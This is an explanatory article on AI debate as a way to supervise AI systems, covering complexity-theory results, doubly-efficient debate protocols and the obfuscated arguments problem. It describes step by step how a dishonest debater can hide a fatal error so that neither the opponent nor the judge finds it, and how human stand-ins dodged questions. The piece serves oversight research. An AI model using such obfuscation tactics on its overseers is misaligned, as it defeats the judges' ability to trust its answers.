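# Efficiency and Stability Assumptions in AI Debate Protocols

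## What is AI debate, and how does complexity theory describe it?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue before a much weaker judge, usually a person, who decides which of them wins. A debate protocol sets the rules for how the systems exchange messages and how the judge's decision turns into a payoff. A developer would train both systems to win under those rules. The training produces honest answers only if honesty is the better strategy. Since 2018, researchers have used computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to prove that honesty is the better strategy under certain rules.

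The need for debate arises from a common way of training AI, in which people rate a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. This breaks down once the raters can no longer tell good work from work that only looks good. In *Writeup*, their account of debate research at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a layperson who hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist then has a strong incentive to be lazy and little incentive to make sure the answers are right.

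Long outputs are also hard to supervise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage matters, because misplaced commas in contracts and laws have cost companies and governments millions, but having a lawyer read a whole contract for each training example would be too expensive. Some faults are not visible in the output. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent that carries out a social science project might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and report only the most surprising one. In mathematics, software can check a formal proof, but people still struggle to follow the work. When OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, most of the papers were hard to read even for experts,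 according to *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system without redoing its work.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to find faults in what the first one says. Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. The rules don't require either system to lie, and both may give the same answer.

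"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. Nobody lists all the considerations, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses. If Alice answered "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she would concede that Alaska was not the best choice.

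A judge can learn something from one line of argument because each debater had a reason to choose the strongest reply available. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end. The comparison depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie in such a game, a claim they leave for experiments to test.

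### Problems, proofs and running time

To study how powerful debate could be in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm.

Complexity theory treats a problem as a yes-or-no question about an input. For example, "Is this number prime?" is a problem, and for the input 91 the answer is no, since 91 is 7 times 13. Theorists measure how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with n, the length of the input. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of n, such as n³. It is exponential if each added symbol multiplies the number of steps, as with 2ⁿ, which doubles. At n = 100, a machine that takes a billion steps a second finishes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second but needs about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and theorists usually use it as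 a stand-in for the problems that are feasible to solve.

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. The class NP contains problems of this kind. Whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof, called a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Whether every problem in NP can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

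Debate extends this ladder. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. The judge H is a polynomial-time algorithm that reads q and everything they wrote, then outputs yes or no.

| Moves before the judge decides | The answer is yes when | Class | Training analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) accepts | P | Imitating human answers |
| Alice gives x | some x makes H(q, x) accept | NP | Learning from human ratings |
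| Alice gives x, Bob replies y | some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every y | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many, in turn | Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob can do | PSPACE | Games with many rounds |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains P and NP, as well as problems such as perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. The 2018 theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. The proof is short because, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move…", which two debaters can play out as a game.

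Counting primes shows how such a game works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to split her claim between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes in the lower half and three in the upper. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges that half. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second claim. She claims one prime in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16, and Bob again challenges the second. Alice finally says that 15 is prime. Until now the judge has only checked that her numbers add up, but now the judge tests 15 and finds that it is 3 times 5. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false half to challenge.

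This is recursive debate, in which a claim splits into subclaims, a debater picks one, and the process repeats until the judge can decide the remaining subclaim. Each split produces q subclaims (the width) and the tree has d levels of splits (the depth), so the whole tree has qᵈ leaves. Here q is 2 and d is 4, and the judge tested one of the 16 leaves.

The judge can do even less work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that any problem a debate can decide efficiently can also be decided by a debate in which the judge reads only about log n bits. In one of the paper's constructions, Alice writes out a whole computation, Bob points to where he sees an error, and the judge checks only that place. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits, though Alice still has to fill in the value of every gate.

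### Human judgement inside the proofs

Unlike the algorithm H, whose code everyone can read, a person's judgement has no code, so later work on debate models it as an oracle, a black box that answers a narrow question in a single step. One such question might be whether a particular medical trial has a clear methodological flaw. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) also uses oracles to model a physician's view of a patient's records and a laboratory test of a new molecule. Debaters may query the oracle too, and this access represents their learned ability to predict what people would say. When the judge queries it, a real person has to answer, so the number of judge queries measures how much human work oversight requires.

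A transcript is the step-by-step record of a computation. Formally, it is the sequence of bits the machine writes, one at each of its T steps. If a person could check each step on its own, the transcript is human-judgeable. Such a transcript contains the full argument and may be far too long for anyone to read.

With an oracle in place, NP covers the problems whose yes-answers have a proof that a polynomial-time procedure can check with the help of human answers. Human answers vary, and the class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur, allows for chance. Merlin supplies a proof and Arthur checks it with some randomness. If the answer is yes, some proof makes Arthur accept with probability above 2/3. If the answer is no, Arthur's probability of accepting is below 1/3 for any proof. For example, the proof could be a long plan in plain language, with an argument for why it will work.

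The oracle is also the reason the method needs two debaters. A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. That theorem relies on the mathematical structure of the computation, and it fails when the computation consults an oracle, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem, but it requires at least one of them to be honest, which Chiesa and colleagues call a strong assumption.

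A successful debate protocol must guarantee completeness and soundness. Suppose again that Alice argues for yes. Completeness means that when yes is correct, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when yes is wrong, an honest Bob keeps the probability of acceptance to at most s, whatever Alice does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. A modest gap is enough because the debate can be repeated and the majority verdict taken. For example, a side that wins 60 per cent of independent debates wins the majority of 101 of them about 98 per cent of the time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) state both guarantees in terms of payoffs, so that an honest debater with a true claim earns at least a known minimum and a dishonest one gains little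 on average over many questions.

### What an unlimited debater has to know

The 2018 theorem gives both debaters arbitrary computing power, and an example shows how much it depends on that assumption. A tree of width 2 and depth 40 has 2⁴⁰ leaves, about 1.1 trillion. A debate follows one path, so Bob makes 40 choices and the judge examines one leaf. But Bob has to make the right choices. If only one leaf is false and he picks branches by tossing a coin, he reaches it about once in 1.1 trillion debates. If each leaf is a human judgement that takes one second, checking them all would take about 35,000 years.

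In the prime-counting game, Bob needs the true count for one half of the range at every level. A Bob with unlimited computing power has it, but a real Bob must calculate it, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers of n bits. That is about a million steps at 40 levels, which any laptop can manage, and 2¹⁰⁰ steps at 200 levels, which would again take 40 trillion years. An honest Alice has the same problem, since she must supply correct counts at every level. The judge's task hardly changes between 40 levels and 200.

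Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies, said that they did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, and listed debaters with unlimited computing power among the simplifications that later theory should remove. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that a winning strategy may exist even if no one can find it. They also doubt that any AI will solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone in PSPACE. They think a system that appears to do so has probably learned regularities in the cases that arise in practice. If they are right, the theorem shows that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor, but leaves open whether trained debaters could play the game it describes. When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one may also offer an argument whose flaw neither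 side can find.

The 2018 model also simplifies the judge, treating it as weak but never wrong. In the game with 16 numbers, Alice wins if the judge makes a single mistake about whether 15 is prime. Longer arguments give the judge more chances to make a mistake that matters. If a conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps to be right and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, at least one is wrong about 63 per cent of the time. Training may magnify such errors. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can learn after d mistakes when every verdict is correct, but where k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. These constructions are worst cases, and don't show how often this would happen in a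 typical subject.

A proof about debate applies to a real argument only if the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation and the argument still holds when its subclaims contain small errors.

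## How can a false argument hide its error from both debaters?

A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument for it is wrong. This is a serious weakness in recursive debate, where the honest debater has to identify the false subclaim at every split. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They named this the obfuscated arguments problem and said they had no fix.

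A few flawed steps make an obfuscated argument invalid, but the argument is so large that a debater searching without guidance is unlikely to find any of them. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can truthfully say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong, which sounds like a weak objection.

Irving and others had warned years earlier that debate might fail where the best play is too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that dishonest debaters can often create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, and in a way that looks like honest play.

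### A number that hides its factors

Their simplest illustration is the question of whether RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, because its makers made it by multiplying two large secret primes. Neither debater can find those primes, but a fast test can show that they exist.

One such test uses a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, which says that if N is an odd prime, 2 raised to the power N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91, the test is whether 2⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1. Since 2¹² is 4,096, or 45 × 91 + 1, it leaves a remainder of 1, and so does its seventh power, 2⁸⁴. Multiplying 2⁸⁴ by 2⁶, or 64, gives 2⁹⁰, which therefore leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation doesn't use or reveal the factors 7 and 13. For RSA-2048, the test takes about 2,000 squarings, which a laptop finishes in a fraction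 of a second.

Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and Bob, who has run the test, argues that it isn't. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the first paper on doubly-efficient debate, describes how Alice can defend her claim. She divides the numbers below N into intervals and claims that each contains no prime factor of N. At most two of these claims are false, because N has only two prime factors. If N were 91 and she used intervals of about ten numbers, the claims for 2–10 and 11–20 would be false and the other seven would be true. Bob could find the false ones by trying a few divisions.

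Bob can't identify the false interval at every split for RSA-2048, because that would amount to factoring the number. The smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so if he could always tell which half of a range contains it, about 1,024 halvings would give him the factor. If he guesses instead, his chance of ending at the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁸. In practically every debate, the judge will divide N by some number that Alice said was not a factor, find that she was right, and declare her the winner.

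Bob can still say that one of her intervals must be wrong, because his test proves that N has factors. But Alice can reply that some step of his proof must be mistaken, though she doesn't know which, because her intervals cover every possibility. If the debate follows either argument down to a single statement, one side will call it correct and the other will call it very probably correct. The difference is that the statements in Bob's proof are always correct, while those in Alice's argument are almost always correct.

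Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat a debate. Bob could persuade the judge that checking a proof of the test is much easier than factoring, so Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof counts for more than his failure to find one in hers. The proof of Fermat's theorem is also short enough for a judge to read in full. The example is useful because it shows the exact limit of Bob's knowledge.

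### Is factoring still hard?

The example assumes that factoring is infeasible, which nobody has proved. People rely on this assumption because many years of attempts have produced no fast method for ordinary computers. RSA encryption also depends on it.

Factoring records have changed recently. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The work involved coordinating computing capacity, not a new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026).

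In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two results on RSA with 1024-bit keys, an old size, and Antipov (2026) gives the figures in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. In the first, AI agents forged a digital signature using 391 core-years (years of work by a single processor core), compared with 1,380 for an earlier team. The attack requires about four billion answers from the signing device and doesn't factor the key. Factoring the same key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years. The second result is a factoring algorithm. After a shared preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, factoring each further 1024-bit key should take about one-thirtieth of the usual computation. That figure comes from a mathematical model, and nobody had implemented the algorithm. Keys of 2048 bits and more remained secure,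 according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

A large quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly using an algorithm that Peter Shor devised in 1994. No such machine exists yet, but Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that estimates of the size needed have fallen from tens of millions of quantum bits to 10,000.

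As of early December 2026, no published method could factor a 2048-bit number on ordinary computers. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so it is unclear whether factoring is affected. If someone published a way to factor 2048-bit numbers on ordinary computers, Bob could name Alice's false interval and the example would fail. Other obfuscated arguments would still work, because they don't all use factoring.

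### Hiding an error with logic alone

Barnes and Christiano give a construction that works for any false claim F, if the debaters can find statements that seem about 50 per cent likely to be true and that neither debater can settle. It uses logical implication, in which "X ⇒ Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false.

Alice wants to defend F. She picks a 50 per cent statement A and makes two claims:

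- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Claims 1 and 2 together prove F, so the judge can find no error in how they combine. But F is false, so exactly one of the claims is false: claim 1 if A is false, or claim 2 if A is true. Bob knows this and still has only an even chance of attacking the false one.

Alice then splits both claims again with two fresh 50 per cent statements, B and C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
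- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 prove A, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 prove A ⇒ F. If A is false, then A ⇒ F is true, so 2.1 and 2.2 are also true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. If B is true, 1.1 is false. If B is false, then B ⇒ A is true while A is false, so 1.2 is false. The case where A is true works the same way, except that whether 2.1 or 2.2 is false depends on C.

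| A | B or C | The only false leaf | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1.1 | 1/4 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 | 1/4 |
| True | C is true | 2.1 | 1/4 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 | 1/4 |

The awkward form of the second split keeps Alice from adding a second error to her argument. If she had defended A with the simpler pair "B" and "B ⇒ A", B might have been false even when A was true. The statement "B ⇒ A" is true whenever A is true. With the awkward form, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim always splits into one true and one false claim. Alice can therefore keep splitting claims without ever having more than one false leaf. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and Bob must concede that each of them is 99.9 per cent likely to be true.

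A dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer if the judge assumes it. She argues that it is true and that her answer follows from it, then repeats the procedure. After many rounds, she has either reached a claim that happens to be true or accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

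### People debating physics

The problem emerged in experiments with human debaters that Barnes and colleagues began at OpenAI in 2019. In each debate, two people who understood the question well, drawn from the project's researchers and hired contractors, stood in for two powerful AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who knew less had to decide between them.

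Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the debaters argue about whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes for each debate.

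The first debates were free exchanges of statements of up to 350 characters, and the judges were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who tended to rush. Even very capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not judge reliably. Dishonest debaters avoided questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. When asked whether uneven density in the ice would change the result, one pretended not to understand and replied with a new question.

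The researchers responded with stricter rules. Debaters had to break their arguments into short claims and then focus on one of them. To deal with ambiguous wording, the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so a debater who changes the meaning of a statement halfway through risks contradicting the copy. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could play the copy. Cross-examination doesn't expose an obfuscated argument, because such an argument doesn't require changing the meaning of any statement. Alice can commit to every detail in advance, since Bob doesn't know which detail to attack.

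Workers from another recruitment platform, Positly, gave poor judgements, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a screening test. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition ensured that the debate questions would be hard for them.

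Barnes and Christiano published three dishonest arguments as trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a subquestion with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the lower questions are meant to imply the dishonest answer above them. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except by checking every node. They could not tell at the early branches which half of the tree contained it.

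Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of honest trees for comparison, and these were no easier to judge. One tree already had around 30 nodes when less than half of it was expanded. In an honest argument about the "Three bergs" problem, only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 nodes, and one node was so poorly supported that the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined it. The largest disagreement at any leaf was about 100 per cent against 96 per cent. Judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

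The 99 per cent follows from how the debate scores probabilities. A logarithmic rule, for example, scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome. Suppose the honest debater gives a statement 99.9 per cent and the dishonest one gives it 96 per cent. The honest debater scores slightly higher than the dishonest one if the statement is true and much lower if it is false. Their expected scores are equal when the judge is about 98.9 per cent sure that the statement is true, so a judge who is 98 per cent sure of a true statement will favour the dishonest debater.

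These trees are worked examples and don't give a failure rate. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, but they did not report how often such arguments won. When a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Why an honest argument looks the same

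To a judge, a long argument with an error that no one has located looks much like a long honest one. In both cases, one debater presents a complicated case and says it probably contains no flaw, while the other says it probably contains one but can't point to it. Checking a few steps seldom helps. In the logical argument with 1,024 leaves, a judge who checks 20 at random will miss the false one 98 per cent of the time.

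The judge needs a rule for these cases, but each obvious rule can let a dishonest debater win. If the judge trusts every argument in which nobody has pointed out a flaw, as the 2019 rules assumed, a dishonest Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. If the judge doubts an argument whenever a debater expresses a general suspicion, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long honest argument by expressing one.

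Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. Dishonest arguments differ from the reasoning that led the debater to her belief, but so do many honest ones. An expert often relies on shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson doesn't share, so to persuade a judge she has to replace them with a longer chain of steps. Dishonest arguments are also long and conjunctive, meaning that they fail if any one of their many steps fails, but the honest physics arguments were too.

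An honest Alice could break the tie by convincing the judge that Bob would have found a flaw if there were one. This works for the primality test. But in physics, her reason might be that she has solved many similar problems and that this approach feels clean while the other feels messy. She learned that intuition from examples, and a debate that proceeds by explicit steps conveys it poorly.

It is not yet known how many subjects allow such arguments. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter points out that the liar has to spread the probability of error thinly over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but may often be recognisably hard elsewhere. A reply adds that factoring is unusual because it allows no partial progress. When the task is to find the best plan or design, Bob can often expose a weak answer by spending more effort and finding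 a better one.

### What limited debaters can support

Before they found the problem, Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify arguments too long for anyone to write out. In theory, cross-examination had extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, but they hoped that real AI systems could represent a huge argument compactly and unpack only the parts the judge needed to see.

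They came to regard this hope as too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which have a proof short enough for Arthur to check. Bob's silence about an argument is informative only if he would have found any flaw in it. When nothing guides him to the flaw, he has to check the whole argument, and in polynomial time he can check only an argument of polynomial length. But Alice could write out an argument of that length, and an AI system trained to imitate human judgement could check every line, so an elaborate debate would not extend the range of conclusions that the judge can trust.

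That excludes much expert knowledge. Experts can be justifiably 90 per cent confident of many answers but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that gives a layperson the same confidence. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions fall into this category.

The loss also affects running time. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that humans cannot judge, and each step expands into 1,000 steps that they can. The full human-judgeable transcript has a million steps. If Bob knows which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, Alice expands only that one, and the debate covers 2,000 steps. If he doesn't know, he has to expand all of them, and the debate again covers about a million steps.

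Bob can also choose subclaims at random and expect to find the lie eventually over many training debates. If the argument has a single flaw, he must pick the one false subclaim out of q at each of d levels, which happens about once in qᵈ debates.

| Width q | Depth d | Debates per exposed flaw, on average | Chance of exposing it at least once in a million debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | Almost 100% |
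| 4 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 61% |
| 5 | 10 | 9,765,625 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 0.01% |

Because lies are rarely exposed, a developer might attach a huge penalty to each one that is. If the judge were perfect, this would make lying a losing strategy on average, although training would still have to wait for the rare debates in which the penalty applies. The penalty works much less well if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one true leaf in 1,000, and the dishonest argument has one false leaf in a million. Out of a million debates, honest debaters then lose 1,000 and dishonest ones lose about 1,001. It takes around a billion debates for chance variation to shrink even to the size of that difference, and in the meantime both receive the huge penalty almost equally often.

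Finding an error by random search takes few tries when an argument fails only if it contains many errors. Barnes and Christiano make an exception for such arguments. If an argument has a million leaves and its conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of them are false, a random path through a false argument ends at a false leaf at least once in ten debates on average. Prover–estimator debate relies on a similar tolerance for small errors. In that protocol, Bob gives a probability for each subclaim and does not have to name the false one.

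## How does doubly-efficient debate keep honesty affordable?

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out her whole argument, so she can't hide an error. Barnes and Christiano had concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions whose proof is short enough to check in full. In their 2023 paper *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that limit and reduce how much people have to check. Bob checks every step, and people look only at the step he disputes.

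"Doubly efficient" refers to limits on both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must run faster still and ask people very few questions. The 2018 model put no limit on the honest debater, so it allowed protocols in which an honest system could win only by searching through every possible solution.

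Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a task as a program, a list of instructions in ordinary language that takes T steps to carry out. Some of the steps are oracle queries, which the debaters answer by predicting what people would say. One debater, Alice, claims the program ends with the answer yes, and the other, Bob, disputes this. The judge is also a program, which applies the rules of the debate and can put queries to real people.

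People take part only during training, while the two systems learn by playing against each other. Afterwards the systems still debate each new question, but nobody rates the result. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

### Halving the computation

The simpler of the paper's protocols for reliable human answers resembles the prime-counting game. For a program with 2²⁰ (about a million) steps, Alice states exactly what the program's memory contains halfway through. Bob says which half of the run contains an error, and Alice then does the same for the midpoint of that half. After 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it, asking a person at most one question.

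Bob can always pick the right half because he can run the program himself and recompute every claim Alice makes. If her midpoint differs from his, the error is in the first half. If it matches but her conclusion is wrong, the error is in the second half. Even if he reruns the disputed stretch every time, he needs only about two million steps in total, because each stretch is half as long as the one before. In the RSA example, by contrast, he knew that one of Alice's intervals was false but would have had to factor the number to find out which.

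For a program with T steps that uses S symbols of memory, Theorem 5.1 gives these costs, ignoring constant factors:

- Each honest debater needs time T log T.
- The judge needs time S log T.
- The judge makes a fixed number of oracle queries, however large T is.

If the program uses S = 10,000 symbols of memory, the judge reads about 200,000 symbols. The best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite takes time of about S², or 100 million here, and doesn't work when the program consults an oracle.

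### Writing out the whole transcript

A program that drafts a long contract may need so much memory that even 20 snapshots are a lot to read. The protocol in Theorem 5.3 avoids this problem. Alice writes out the whole transcript of the computation. Bob names one step he says is wrong and the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the step follows from them.

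To find an error, Bob runs the program and looks for the first entry where Alice's transcript differs from his own. All the earlier entries are correct, so Alice must have computed that entry incorrectly. If Alice is honest, every entry follows from the earlier ones, and Bob could not find an error even with unlimited computing power.

The protocol uses cross-examination, in which the judge can also question copies of the debaters. A developer can create a copy of a language model debater by deleting the earlier messages from its input. If Alice could adjust her transcript after hearing Bob's objection, she could change an earlier entry to make the disputed step look right. A copy that has not seen the objection cannot do this, so the judge can ask for a few entries without reading the rest.

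The judge's time is now about l log T, where l is the length of one oracle query. In the million-step program, specifying a position in the transcript takes 20 bits. If the disputed step is a question of 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters, the judge's software handles roughly 42,000 bits. One person then answers that one question. If each step needs 30 seconds of human attention, the debate uses 30 seconds of a person's time, while checking all million steps would take more than four years of full-time work.

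This result holds even when a single wrong step among a million can overturn the conclusion, because Bob will find that step. With only one prover, nobody would point it out. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if a result depends on every oracle answer being right, a judge with a single prover has to check every answer.

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AI systems with equal abilities, at least one of which is truthful. The objection about equal abilities is weak for doubly-efficient debate, because an honest debater beats a far stronger opponent as long as it can run the program and predict people's answers. But the protocol still needs an honest debater, because the judge accepts a false claim if Alice lies and Bob keeps quiet.

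### When Alice has to find the solution

In many tasks, the debaters have no program that leads to the answer. For example, a user may ask for a plan, and Alice has to think of one and argue that it will work. Theorem 7.1 covers these cases when a program that uses human answers can check the proposed solution. Alice first states her solution, which is the witness in the definition of NP. The debate is then about the program that checks it, and the judge does the same amount of work as in Theorem 5.3.

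The time limit on the honest debaters applies only once they have the witness. The theorem therefore limits the time needed to defend a good plan, but not the time needed to find one. If a good plan exists and Alice fails to think of it, Bob wins by finding the fault in whatever she proposed, so his victory doesn't rule out a better plan.

### How little the judge has to read

The 2026 paper *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict when the honest side plays well. For a circuit with a million gates, 23 bits are enough. Twenty identify the gate that Bob disputes, and three give the values that Alice wrote down for that gate and its two inputs.

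No judge can do much better on a problem whose answer depends on all its input bits. A judge can use the bits already read to choose where to read next, so a judge who reads three bits has one possible place for the first, two for the second and four for the third, or seven in all. In general, a judge who reads b bits has at most 2ᵇ − 1 possible places to read. These must include every bit that can affect the answer, so with a million such bits the judge needs to read about 20. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits.

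The paper's main theorem gives a logarithmic bound for every problem that a debate can decide efficiently, including the hardest ones in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is. The 20-bit figure fits problems with small circuits, but the theorem allows it to be multiplied by a constant. If the judge's original check would take a circuit of a trillion gates, the construction uses 43 bits.

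Both numbers are tiny, so reading time doesn't limit debate. But the theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and it leaves out human judgement. The paper lists both limitations as open problems.

### Rival servers

Computer scientists had used competing provers for practical purposes before anyone applied them to AI safety. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, studies a weak computer that pays several servers to run the same computation. The weak computer gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. The researchers built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

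*Verde* (2025) applies the same idea to training and running neural networks. When the hired companies report different results, a referee compares their records of the program's intermediate states and narrows the dispute to a small segment of the program. If all the companies are dishonest, the referee accepts one of their wrong answers.

The approach also reduces the number of expensive experiments needed. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes a researcher who must choose between two AI models that predict how proteins interact. Testing a single prediction means making the proteins and imaging them. Two competing provers report the test results. If they disagree anywhere, the researcher runs one of the disputed experiments and from then on relies on the prover who reported its result correctly.

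These methods need a fact that is the same every time someone checks it, and human judgements vary too much for that. *Verde* even requires honest computers to produce results that are identical down to the last bit.

### When people give different answers

Out of 100 reviewers, 75 might say that a study has a clear methodological flaw, while the rest disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this disagreement by treating each oracle query as a question to a randomly chosen person, which makes the program's final answer random too. That answer must be yes with probability above 2/3 when yes is correct, and below 1/3 when it isn't.

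Alice can now also cheat by misstating the probability of each human answer by an amount too small for Bob to detect. Over T steps, errors of about 1/T each can add up to a large change in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to programs that tolerate small shifts in these probabilities.

They call a program K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if the following holds for every input x and every other oracle O′:

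|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

If K is 10, changing every human probability by at most 0.1 percentage points changes the final probability by less than 1 point. Every program with T steps satisfies the condition for some K of order T, so the question is how much smaller K can be. Prover–estimator debate uses a related condition, ρ-stability, which applies to each split of a claim.

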